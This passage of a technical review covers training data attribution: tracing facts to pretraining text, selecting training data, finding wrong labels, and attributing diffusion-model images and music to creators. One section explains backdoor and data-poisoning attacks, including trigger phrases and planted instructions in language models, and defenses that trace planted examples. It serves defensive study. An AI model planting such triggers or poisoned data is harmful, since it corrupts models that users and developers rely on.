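4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is an approximation to the Hessian that reduces the weight of directions many gradients share.
5. Divide the vector by its length.

The influence score is the inner product of the two vectors. Without the last step, the score would contain R⁻¹ where an influence function has the inverse Hessian.

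The main novelty is that R depends on the task. With an R computed only from training data, the top passages often resembled the wording of the question, such as "is located in the following country", whatever the fact. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed in a matrix computed from the queries:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{training}}$$

All the query gradients share the directions that correspond to the template, so the method gives these directions less weight. The researchers chose λ so that this reduction affected about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions.

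"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its pretraining data, without first filtering the passages. The stored vectors took up 87 terabytes. The queries were 5,415 facts, and a separate language model judged whether each retrieved passage supported the fact. A manual check found that about 12% of these judgments were wrong.

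To measure influence, they again gave the finished model one extra training step on a single passage at a time, and averaged the rise in the correct answer's probability over the top ten passages for every query:

| Method | MRR for supporting passages | Facts with support in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
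| Gradient inner product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Both gradient baselines include the optimizer correction from step 2. BM25 found support for far more facts than TrackStar did, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much. Most of the gain over the plain inner product came from dividing by length, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise ranked high.

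### Why support and influence differ

A passage can make an answer more likely without stating it. For instance, when the question was where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu. A model that has learned little about the runner may predict Addis Ababa because the name is Ethiopian, and text about other people with that name would strengthen the prediction. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, a top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Overall, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

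Other differences come from errors in the method. For the question of where Cadillac was formed, for example, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and video games.

Among facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. The share was lower for the most common facts, possibly because of saturation, where the model learns a fact early and its gradients are small by the end of training. The one-step test has the same weakness, because a passage the model learned a fact from long ago may have little further effect.

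Influence and support agreed more closely in larger models and later in training, so the gap between them may be smaller in today's models. Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers that were scored as wrong. TrackStar found support for 28.5% of them, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the benchmark lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, but the model called him an actor. Most of the other top passages matched only part of the query or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information.

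### Searching for exact words

A simpler approach is to look for the model's exact words in its training data. The difficulty is searching trillions of tokens quickly. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, do this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of what follows. For "to be or not to be", the list is:

| Starting word | Text from there to the end |
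|---|---|
| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
| 4 | not to be |
| 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. A search for "to be" finds the last two rows, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 5 and 1. Because the list is sorted, each comparison rules out half of the remaining rows, so about 40 comparisons can find the first match in a trillion tokens.

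The index stores only the positions and the original text, which takes 7 bytes per token. For a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 10 terabytes. One computer built that index in two days. Counting a phrase's occurrences takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase is. The researchers indexed four public datasets with a total of 5 trillion tokens.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to build a public tool for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute. For the largest of these, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data. It takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply of 450 tokens:

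1. Find every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the reply. The tool multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words.
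3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the whole reply as the query.

The first step needs only one search per token, in which the tool looks up the reply from that token to the end. This text is almost never in the index, but the entries on either side of where it would be include the longest match.

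OLMoTrace's makers warn that the documents it finds should not be read as causes of the model's reply, or as evidence or citations for it. OLMoTrace searches only after the model has finished writing, whereas a chatbot that searches the web before answering receives the pages it finds as part of its input.

Even human-written text matches a large dataset surprisingly often. Liu, Min and colleagues compared such documents with a dataset of 360 billion tokens, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with them. At least half of the tokens followed six tokens that also appeared in the same order somewhere in the dataset. A short match is therefore weak evidence of copying. A long, unusual match is much stronger evidence, but the matching text may still have many sources.

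Exact search also misses sources that use different words. In a test on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke long matches into short, common pieces. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of another method. In ordinary text, *LMEnt* (2025) points out that a search for a football team's full name is less likely to find documents that call it "The Bills" or just "the team". *LMEnt* therefore provides a set of models and a training set with every mention of an entity marked.

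### Removing facts and training again

Retraining can test whether a model learns a fact from the passages that state it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of the early training of two OLMo 2 models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters). They chose facts that a model had first learned during a stretch, such as the capital of France, and replaced related documents with unrelated ones.

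Replacing every document that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", reduced the models' accuracy on those facts. But accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than it would be from always guessing the most common answer for that kind of fact. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, even though this replaced 17% to 44% of the documents.

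Documents with only one of the names therefore seem to help a model learn a fact. Other explanations are possible, though, because earlier training data had already included both names together, and the search would have missed documents that used another name for one of them.

The same study provides evidence that BM25 finds passages that matter to the model. For multiple-choice questions that the models had just learned to answer, the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents that BM25 ranked highest for each question. The larger model's accuracy on questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 85% to 47%. Replacing documents chosen by text embeddings lowered it to 57%, and BM25's choices had the larger effect in all six comparisons. BM25's passages had little effect on a finished model in Chang and colleagues' one-step test, but they had a large effect here, while the model was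 still learning. The study did not test gradient methods, so it can't show whether their choices would have had a larger effect.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from a much longer training run. They took a small model trained on English, trained it further on 60 billion tokens of Persian, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with four plausible wrong answers for each:

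| Persian training data | Share removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| Full dataset | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences that mention both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those that mention the subject | 8.1% | 28.0% |

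Removing the sentences with both names lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and removing the other sentences about the subject lowered it by another 7.6. More than half of the loss came from sentences that don't state the fact on their own, though some may state it together with their neighbors, as when one sentence names a person and the next says where "she" was born. Oji and colleagues think the model learns from this wider context. The random removals show that the loss was not simply due to having less text, and the neutral sentences show that seeing the name alone doesn't help.

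These results agree with *Under the Influence*, where removing sentences that state a fact had a small effect. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes a more drastic approach, replacing names with placeholders throughout pretraining to limit how many facts a model can learn, although its software misses 10% to 13% of the mentions.

For many facts, there may be no single source document. A search can still show whether the training data support a statement, which is often what a reader needs.

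### Which models can be traced

All of these methods need the training data, which many developers keep secret. Anyone can download Llama 3's parameters, for example, but those are not enough to apply the methods, and Meta has not released the text the model was trained on.

The OLMo models are the most useful exception, because the Allen Institute publishes their data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Nadkarni and colleagues needed all of these to repeat parts of the training. Olmo 3, a later version, also works with OLMoTrace, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The Pythia models and the smaller LMEnt models also have public training data. Companies could run the same searches on their private data, but outsiders would have to trust the results.

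## Does attribution help in choosing good training data and finding bad examples?

Developers can run attribution on their own private data to help decide what to train on. They often have far more text than they can use, and some of it makes a model worse at the task they care about. One approach is to score every example by its influence on that task and train on the ones with the best scores. The scores don't have to predict the results of retraining exactly, but the selected data must beat random data by enough to justify the extra computation.

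### Selecting by predicted influence

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, select fine-tuning data for a particular skill, using a few examples of that skill as queries. They first fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four passes, saving a checkpoint after each. At every checkpoint, they compute the update Γ that the Adam optimizer would make for each candidate example, and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. The score of candidate z for query q is

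$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(q,\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

where η̄ᵢ is the average learning rate during pass i. This is TracIn adapted to Adam. It uses cosine similarity because short replies tend to have larger gradients, so they would otherwise get the highest scores.

LESS selected the top 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of three tests. Three models trained on the selected examples had accuracy 0.6 to 3.7 points higher than when trained on a random 5%, and in five of the nine cases accuracy was also higher than with the full dataset. The short initial fine-tuning run was essential. Without it and the Adam correction, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 46.2, compared with 49.3 for the full method and 46.0 for random data. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU, but developers can reuse the stored vectors for new tasks. Data selected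 with the 7-billion-parameter model also helped a larger model and one from a different family.

*DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) selects pretraining data by using TRAK to estimate a linear datamodel, which predicts the loss on each target example from the passages included in training. It averages the datamodel's weights over all target examples and keeps the passages that lower the predicted loss most. To save computation, it calculates the weights with four 125-million-parameter models and trains larger models on the selected passages.

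DsDm selected training data from 217 million passages of web text, and its targets were a reading test, a trivia test and a test of predicting a passage's last word. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 38.3% on 15 benchmarks after training on the selected data, compared with 36.3% after training on random data. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random data with twice the computation also reached 38.3%. Two standard filters that favor text resembling Wikipedia and books did slightly worse than random selection. Some of the text that DsDm selected looked useless to a human reader, including a page of nonsense sentences about adventurers. Most of the improvement was in reading comprehension and world knowledge, which two of the targets also test, so the choice of targets matters.

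Engstrom and colleagues say the method takes relatively little computation, but that depends on the size of the final model. At the usual ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, scoring the whole pool with four small models takes roughly three times as much computation as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model once. Selecting data this way therefore saves computation only if the final model is larger or developers reuse the scores.

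In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) measure influence directly for a small sample of passages. They train the current model for one step on a single passage and record how much the loss on a reference task falls. They then train BERT, a small language model, to predict this fall from a passage's text, and use it to score the rest of the pool. They repeat the procedure every 10,000 steps because a passage's influence changes during training. One passage ranked near the very top of 80,000 at step 20,000 but about 23,000th at step 30,000.

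Yu and colleagues compared several methods by pretraining models on 25 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests, with total computation relative to random selection in brackets:

| Method | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% (1.0) | 46.4% (1.0) |
| LESS | 44.6% (38.8) | not tested |
| DsDm | 44.9% (1.7) | 46.7% (1.2) |
| Quality ratings learned from GPT-3.5 | 45.2% (4.1) | 46.9% (2.1) |
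| Removing passages with similar meanings | 45.2% (1.2) | 47.1% (1.1) |
| MATES | 45.8% (1.3) | 47.5% (1.1) |

MATES did best and added little computation. With it, the larger model matched the accuracy of random selection using 43% of the computation, data selection included. However, MATES beat simply removing near-duplicates by only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

### Why the best examples can make a poor set

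These three methods score each example separately, so they can select many redundant ones. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LESS gives two identical examples equally high scores, as if the second would help as much as the first.

Suppose the loss on a validation set is ½(2 − x)² + ½(1.5 − y)², and both parameters, x and y, start at 0. A training step on example A or its duplicate B raises x by 1, and a step on example C raises y by 1. The gradient scores are 2 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C, so the two top-ranked examples are A and B. Using both in one step lowers the loss by 2. Using A and C would lower it by 2.5, because B reduces the loss less once A has moved x.

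Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GREATS*, correct for this by selecting examples one at a time at every training step. If S contains the examples already selected from the current batch, the score of example i is

$$\eta\,g_i^\top g_{\text{val}}-\eta^2 g_i^\top H\sum_{j\in S}g_j$$

Here g_val is the gradient of the validation loss and H is its Hessian, which the method replaces with the identity matrix to save computation. The second term lowers the score of examples that resemble those already in S. In the example above, selecting A lowers B's score from 2 to 1, so the method selects C next. NASH, the Shapley-based method described earlier, also tends to select varied examples.

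GREATS trained a Llama 2 model on half of each batch, chosen using five validation examples. The model scored 54.2% on nine subjects from the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with 50.4% when trained on whole batches. On a test of questions in several languages, the gain was 0.7 points. GREATS uses the same shortcut as In-Run Data Shapley to avoid forming a separate gradient for each example, so training processed only 6% fewer examples per second in a speed test on a small GPT model.

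The benefit is less clear in pretraining, where Wang, Wu and colleagues found only a marginal improvement. *OPUS* (2026) compared several methods on ten tests. GREATS averaged 39.2, while several filters that rate text quality before training averaged 40.6 to 40.7. The OPUS method, which also selects data at every step, averaged 41.8, so step-by-step selection can still beat such filters.

### Simpler methods often do as well

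In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether selection methods still work on the much larger data pools that developers use for real chatbots. Their best method, RDS+, averages the model's last-layer representations over all tokens in each candidate and query, giving later tokens more weight. It ranks candidates by cosine similarity to each query, then cycles through the queries, adding the best remaining match for each.

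For each of seven tasks, they selected 10,000 examples and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model. The table gives the average score:

| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Examples with the highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Text embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

LESS beat random selection, but RDS+ was better on average and improved with the larger pool. LESS would have needed three gradient computations for each of the 5.8 million examples. LESS did better than RDS+ on some tasks, such as the multilingual questions, where it scored 57.5 against 52.3. Every method except random selection was run only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

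In Xia and colleagues' experiments, representation similarity did worse than random selection. Their version used only the last token's representation, which may explain much of the difference. A weak baseline can make a gradient method look necessary. *DATE-LM* similarly warns that extra steps, such as sampling for variety, can hide how much the attribution scores contribute.

RDS+ also takes computation, and Ivison and colleagues found that its results justified this only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. A model trained on that many selected examples, 6% of the pool, was about as good as one trained on the whole pool. A poor choice of queries can still spoil the result. When they used general chat questions as queries instead of examples of the test tasks, RDS+ scored 50.4 on one pool, against 47.5 for random data, but only 67.3 against 74.7 on another.

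More recent studies have improved on RDS+ without using influence scores. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reduces the overlap between the numbers in each representation, which gave scores about 1.4 to 1.5 points higher than RDS+ and slightly higher than training on all 2 million examples. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* keeps every example but adjusts each one's learning rate during training based on similarity. It reports better results than selecting data in advance with the same amount of computation.

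For fine-tuning, representation similarity therefore seems the better default. Influence methods are easier to justify in pretraining, where selection takes a smaller share of the total compute, but the gains are usually only one or two points. The largest of these tests used models with under 2 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much today's largest models would gain.

### Finding wrong labels

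Suppose a photograph of a dog has the label "cat". Other photographs of dogs teach the model to call it a dog, so the model learns the label "cat" for it almost entirely from this one example. Removing the example from training would sharply raise the loss on that label, so its self-influence is high. Training on it also makes the model worse at recognizing similar dogs, so its average contribution to accuracy on correctly labeled images, measured for example by its Shapley value, is likely to be low or negative.

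In tests by Garima and colleagues and Bae and colleagues, where a tenth of the labels were wrong, the 20% of images with the highest self-influence included over 80% of the errors, about four times as many as a random check of the same size would find. However, close to 60% of the images in that group had correct labels. If only 1% of all labels were wrong and the top 20% included the same share of the errors, about 96% of the images in it would have correct labels.

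The main cause of false alarms is that rare but correct examples also have high self-influence, because the model can't learn them from the rest of the training set. Deleting every flagged example can therefore reduce accuracy. When Feldman and Zhang removed the most memorized images from ImageNet, accuracy fell by more than when they removed random ones. Having a person check the flagged examples is safer. Data values can help separate rare but correct examples from bad ones, since a correct example should improve predictions on similar cases, but only if the validation set contains such cases.

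A similar problem affects methods that prefer difficult examples. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) introduces Loom, which matches each example's gradient against the rest of its batch and so needs no separate validation set. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters after corrupting some of the replies in its training data. The table gives average accuracy on four tests, and the share of selected examples that were corrupted when 20% of the data was:

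| Method | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted | Corrupted share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 54.2% | 51.1% | 47.4% | 20.0% |
| Highest loss | 52.8% | 47.2% | 41.9% | 43.6% |
| GREATS | 54.6% | 52.7% | 50.1% | 9.8% |
| Loom | 56.5% | 55.4% | 53.3% | 3.6% |

Selecting the examples with the highest loss more than doubled the share of bad data. GREATS halved that share, which accounted for most of its benefit, since it gained only 0.4 points on clean data. Loom did best, though matching against the batch could also exclude rare but correct examples.

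### Tracing planted examples

An attacker can plant training examples that make a model give a chosen wrong answer to particular inputs. In a backdoor attack, the wrong answer appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. If the attacker can add only a few examples, each must have a large effect, and attribution can be used to look for examples with large effects.

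Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, use this idea to trace an attack from a suspicious output:

1. Compute the influence of every training example on each prediction worth checking.
2. Flag predictions that have an unusual number of highly influential examples.
3. Remove those examples and retrain.

Ordinary influence scores often miss planted examples that the model has learned well, because those examples have low loss and therefore small gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd correct for this by dividing each gradient by its length. Their best method, GAS, sums the resulting cosine similarities over training checkpoints. This normalization would be a poor choice for finding wrong labels, because mislabeled examples often stand out by their large gradients.

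One experiment demonstrates the problem with a classifier trained on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled as airplanes. When the query was another handwritten zero, the training zeros should have ranked highest, since nothing else in the data resembles them. Existing methods consistently failed to do this. Normalization improved the area under the precision-recall curve by a factor of up to 25.

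In tests on images, text and speech, GAS often found all the planted examples without flagging any clean ones. Finding a single targeted input was enough to disable the attack on almost all the others. But the defender has to check at least one input that the attacker targeted (for a backdoor, one that contains the trigger), so the method is better suited to investigating a known incident than to certifying that a dataset is clean.

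The evidence that attribution helps is weaker for language models. Deleting the top 20% of f-INE's ranking would still leave many of the planted political instructions in the training data. In Li and colleagues' backdoor test with five trigger phrases, influence methods did far worse than representation similarity.

### Backdoors and ordinary features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. A trigger is a feature that strongly predicts a label, and ordinary data contain many such features. For example, adding antlers to a picture makes some classifiers more likely to call it a deer, although nobody planted that association. If an attacker chose a natural-looking trigger, such as a hat, the training data alone would not reveal whether someone had planted the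 association.

This causes false alarms in practice. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of a backdoor-detection competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural features that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on examples with the feature when its training data included exactly k other examples with it. The feature's strength is

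$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

An effective backdoor must have high strength for some k, because the model cannot respond to the trigger without the planted examples but responds reliably with them. Any ordinary feature stronger than the backdoor would itself make a better backdoor.

They estimate strength with datamodels, which give the effect of every training example on every other. They then search for a group whose members raise each other's margins much more than other examples do. An exact search is impractical, so they run an approximate one many times, remove the examples that appear most often in the results, and retrain.

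The datamodel defense was tested on eight attacks that altered between 1.5% and 10% of CIFAR-10. Before the defense, accuracy on images containing the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. Afterward, it was 83% to 85% for every attack, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An existing defense, based on the assumption that planted examples do not improve accuracy on clean data, did better against six of the attacks but left accuracy at 71% against another. The datamodel defense was more consistent but required training 100,000 models for each attack.

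It also nearly failed against one attack that altered 5% of the data. Random halves of the training set contained so many planted examples that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Two identical copies of an example cause the same problem, because neither has an effect while the other is present. The estimated strengths separated planted from clean examples with an AUC of only 0.61, but reducing the subsets to 30% of the data raised this to 0.99. A defender who doesn't know how many examples an attacker planted would have to try several subset sizes.

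## Can generated images and music be traced to creators who could be paid?

A good ranking of training examples is enough to find a planted one, but paying creators for their contributions to a generated image or song also requires accurate score sizes, because any error in the size of a score moves money from one creator to another.

Most image generators and many music generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise ε to an image x and train the network to predict that noise, at noise levels t that range from barely visible to overwhelming. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of many steps. The training loss is the average squared error of the predicted noise:

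$$L(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\rVert^2$$

Here xₜ is the noisy image and ε_θ is the network's prediction.

The natural quantity to measure is the probability of generating a particular image, but it depends on every step of the generation process and is hard to compute, so researchers usually substitute the loss on the finished image. That loss averages over all the steps, even though the early ones determine layout and color and the last ones add only fine texture. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) therefore applies TRAK to individual steps. In its results, the strongest opponents, meaning the training images with the most negative scores, looked more and more like the generated image toward the end of the process.

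### A wrong formula that works better

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, applied TRAK to finished images and discovered by accident that a measurement with no theoretical justification worked better. Their version, D-TRAK, replaces the loss with ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², the squared size of the network's prediction, which ignores whether the prediction is right. The table gives the LDS for generated images, with gradients averaged over 100 noise levels:

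| Training data | Image similarity (CLIP) | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Artworks in two styles | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Artworks in five styles | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The two gradients suggest a partial explanation:

$$\nabla\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2=2(\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon)^\top\nabla\varepsilon_\theta,\qquad \nabla\lVert\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2=2\,\varepsilon_\theta^\top\nabla\varepsilon_\theta$$

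The gradient of the training loss and the gradient D-TRAK uses both contain ∇ε_θ, which describes how the network's noise prediction changes with its parameters. In the loss gradient, ∇ε_θ is multiplied by the prediction's error, while in D-TRAK it is multiplied by the prediction itself. If the true noise on two pixels is (1, −1) and the network predicts (0.9, −1.1), the error is (−0.1, −0.1), which is small and no longer resembles the noise. Zheng and colleagues suspect that D-TRAK keeps more of the information in ∇ε_θ, but they don't have a full explanation.

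*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correct measurement can give better results than the one D-TRAK uses. TRAK and D-TRAK estimate curvature from products of the same gradients they use for scoring, so changing the measurement also changes the curvature estimate. With EK-FAC and a Gauss-Newton matrix designed for diffusion models, ordinary influence functions predicted changes in the loss better than D-TRAK in every setting tested. They also needed less tuning of the damping, which is useful because proper tuning requires retraining many models.

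Puzzlingly, the loss at a high noise level often predicted changes at a lower level better than the lower level's own loss did. The scores also predicted too often that removing training data would lower the loss on a generated image. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the method useful for exploring a model but not yet accurate enough for copyright disputes.

### Unlearning the output

Another approach works in reverse, by making the model forget the generated image and checking which training images it then predicts worse. The influence formula justifies this when the measurement is a loss, because it then multiplies two loss gradients and an inverse Hessian, and swapping the gradients doesn't change the result.

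In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, the query's gradient was (1, 1). Unlearning the query moves the parameters by H⁻¹∇f, which is (0.01, 1). This raises the loss on example A, with gradient (10, 0), by 0.1 and the loss on example B, with gradient (0, 1), by 1. These scores are the same as before, but computing them required no training gradients. However, every new output needs its own unlearning run and another pass over the training set.

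Small changes to the unlearning procedure greatly affect the results. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called MUCS, which raises the loss on the generated image while continuing to train on the real data. It stops when the model predicts the image about as badly as an untrained network would. It then compares each training image's loss before and after unlearning, using the same random noise both times.

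To test it, they generated 20 images, removed the top-ranked 2% of the training data for each, and retrained from scratch without any of those examples. They then generated the images again from the same starting noise. The table gives the probability that removing the top-ranked data changed an image more than removing random data did, averaged over four ways of comparing images. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

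| Method | CIFAR-10 | Artworks | Captioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning method from 2024 (AbU) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Image similarity (CLIP) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| D-TRAK | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), another gradient method | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

This is good evidence for MUCS because it comes from real retraining, although Serrà and colleagues tuned the older unlearning methods only on CIFAR-10. The consistent noise was the most important detail, and without it the scores on captioned photographs fell by 19%. MUCS beat plain image similarity by only 0.04 on those photographs, the most varied of the three datasets.

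Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adapted unlearning to text. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model, trains one to forget a generated text and the other to learn it better, and ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two. They tested it on small GPT-2-type models by training for one step on the 20 top-ranked passages and measuring how much the probability of the generated text changed:

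| Method | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 8.9% | 42.8% |
| TrackStar | 10.3% | 60.6% |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 14.5% | 258.5% |
| BM25 | 68.3% | 104.4% |
| DABGO | 76.7% | 470.7% |

DABGO's lead was much larger for books, where style matters more than facts. The test has two weaknesses. It counts a fall in probability as a success, just like a rise, and TrackStar ran without its correction for the query's wording. In a small retraining check on four generated texts, removing the training data DABGO selected raised the loss more than removing the data selected by any other method.

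### Models trained on a known source

Researchers can also test attribution by fine-tuning a generator on a few chosen works, so that they know the correct sources. Yu and Liu (2026) did this for music in *TrueMuse*, following an earlier test for images. They made 648 versions of three music generators, each fine-tuned on one to six clips of a melody, instrument, musician or genre. They then searched for the source clips among 228,000 unrelated ones by measuring the similarity between numerical summaries of the audio.

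With the best of four audio models, the ten closest matches included only 40% of the source clips on average, or 44% after extra training for the task. Across all four models, the share was 47% for instruments, 31% for musicians and 10% for genres. For musicians, increasing the number of fine-tuning clips from three to six lowered the share from 35% to 21%. A commercial model learns from far more music, so these tests are probably easier than the real task. The tests also count every source clip as a cause of the output, without checking what the model would have produced if one were missing.

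### Attribution decay

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested how much a generated image can change when training leaves out one image, one person's photographs or one artist's work.

Their generator, which builds on their earlier *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Each artist's work trains a different combination of networks. With four networks and two per artist, six artists can each have a unique pair. Switching off networks 1 and 2 removes every trace of the artist assigned to that pair, while everyone else's work remains in network 3 or 4. Twenty networks with ten per artist could handle 184,756 artists.

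The researchers trained 24 of these ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images. For each generated image, they measured the largest change that any single omission could cause, keeping the starting noise fixed. The average change shrank steadily as the training set grew, whether they omitted images, people or artists, a pattern they call attribution decay. The decay also appeared when they omitted one of 96 random parts of the data at every dataset size, so the shrinking share of each image is not the only cause. To check the ensemble results, they retrained 1,282 ordinary models on small datasets and again found the decay.

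Similarity search became less reliable too. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. After the researchers removed all of Jones's paintings, the ensemble produced almost the same picture.

Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing an output to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for current image generators. The trend makes this plausible, but commercial models train on up to a billion images, about 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble. Outputs with no source at all were also rare where the researchers could test for them. Only 14 of 3,731 generated black-and-white digits stayed identical whichever unit of data the researchers removed.

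Memorized images are a clear exception. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which large commercial models produced near copies of training images about once in a million outputs. They suggest that developers could avoid attributable outputs by generating images until one barely changes no matter which training data is omitted.

Duplicates would defeat this filter. If two people each post the same photograph and the model reproduces it, leaving out either person's images changes nothing because the other copy remains. The filter would therefore approve an exact copy. Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy causes the decay and that removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute.

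A large group of training examples can also affect an output when no single member does. The whole training set is responsible for every output, and MUCS often found 2% of the data whose removal changed an image noticeably. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, with enough training data, removing a random half barely changed the probability of generating a given image. Attribution decay therefore rules out many claims that one artist was necessary for an image, but it does not show that artists collectively contributed nothing.

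### Dividing a royalty

Suppose a generated image earns a royalty of $1, and the model learned from 1,000 artists with equally many works. The model can make the image as long as its training data includes at least one of ten artists who paint in a similar way. Different payment rules then give very different results:

| Rule | Who receives the $1 |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | Nobody |
| Shapley value | The ten similar artists, 10 cents each |
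| Closest match | One of the ten |
| Equal payment per work | All 1,000 artists, 0.1 cents each |

A Shapley royalty scheme can thus pay creators even when attribution decay means that no single removal has a noticeable effect. But if all 1,000 artists were interchangeable, Shapley values would pay each of them 0.1 cents, the same as a flat rate. The more redundant the data, the less a compute-intensive Shapley calculation improves on a flat rate. The scheme would also need protection against people who submit copies.

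*Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes a royalty system for music based on the causal influence of training data on generated music. The proposal is modeled on Content ID, which YouTube uses to match uploaded videos with copyrighted material. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) judges that estimates of causal influence are not yet reliable enough for royalties, because checking them requires retraining the model.

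In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) found that some music attribution scores credited nearly the same tracks for every query. Paying musicians by those scores would reward a few of them whatever people generated. The paper's checks can detect this failure without retraining the model. On a model small enough to retrain, the checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did.

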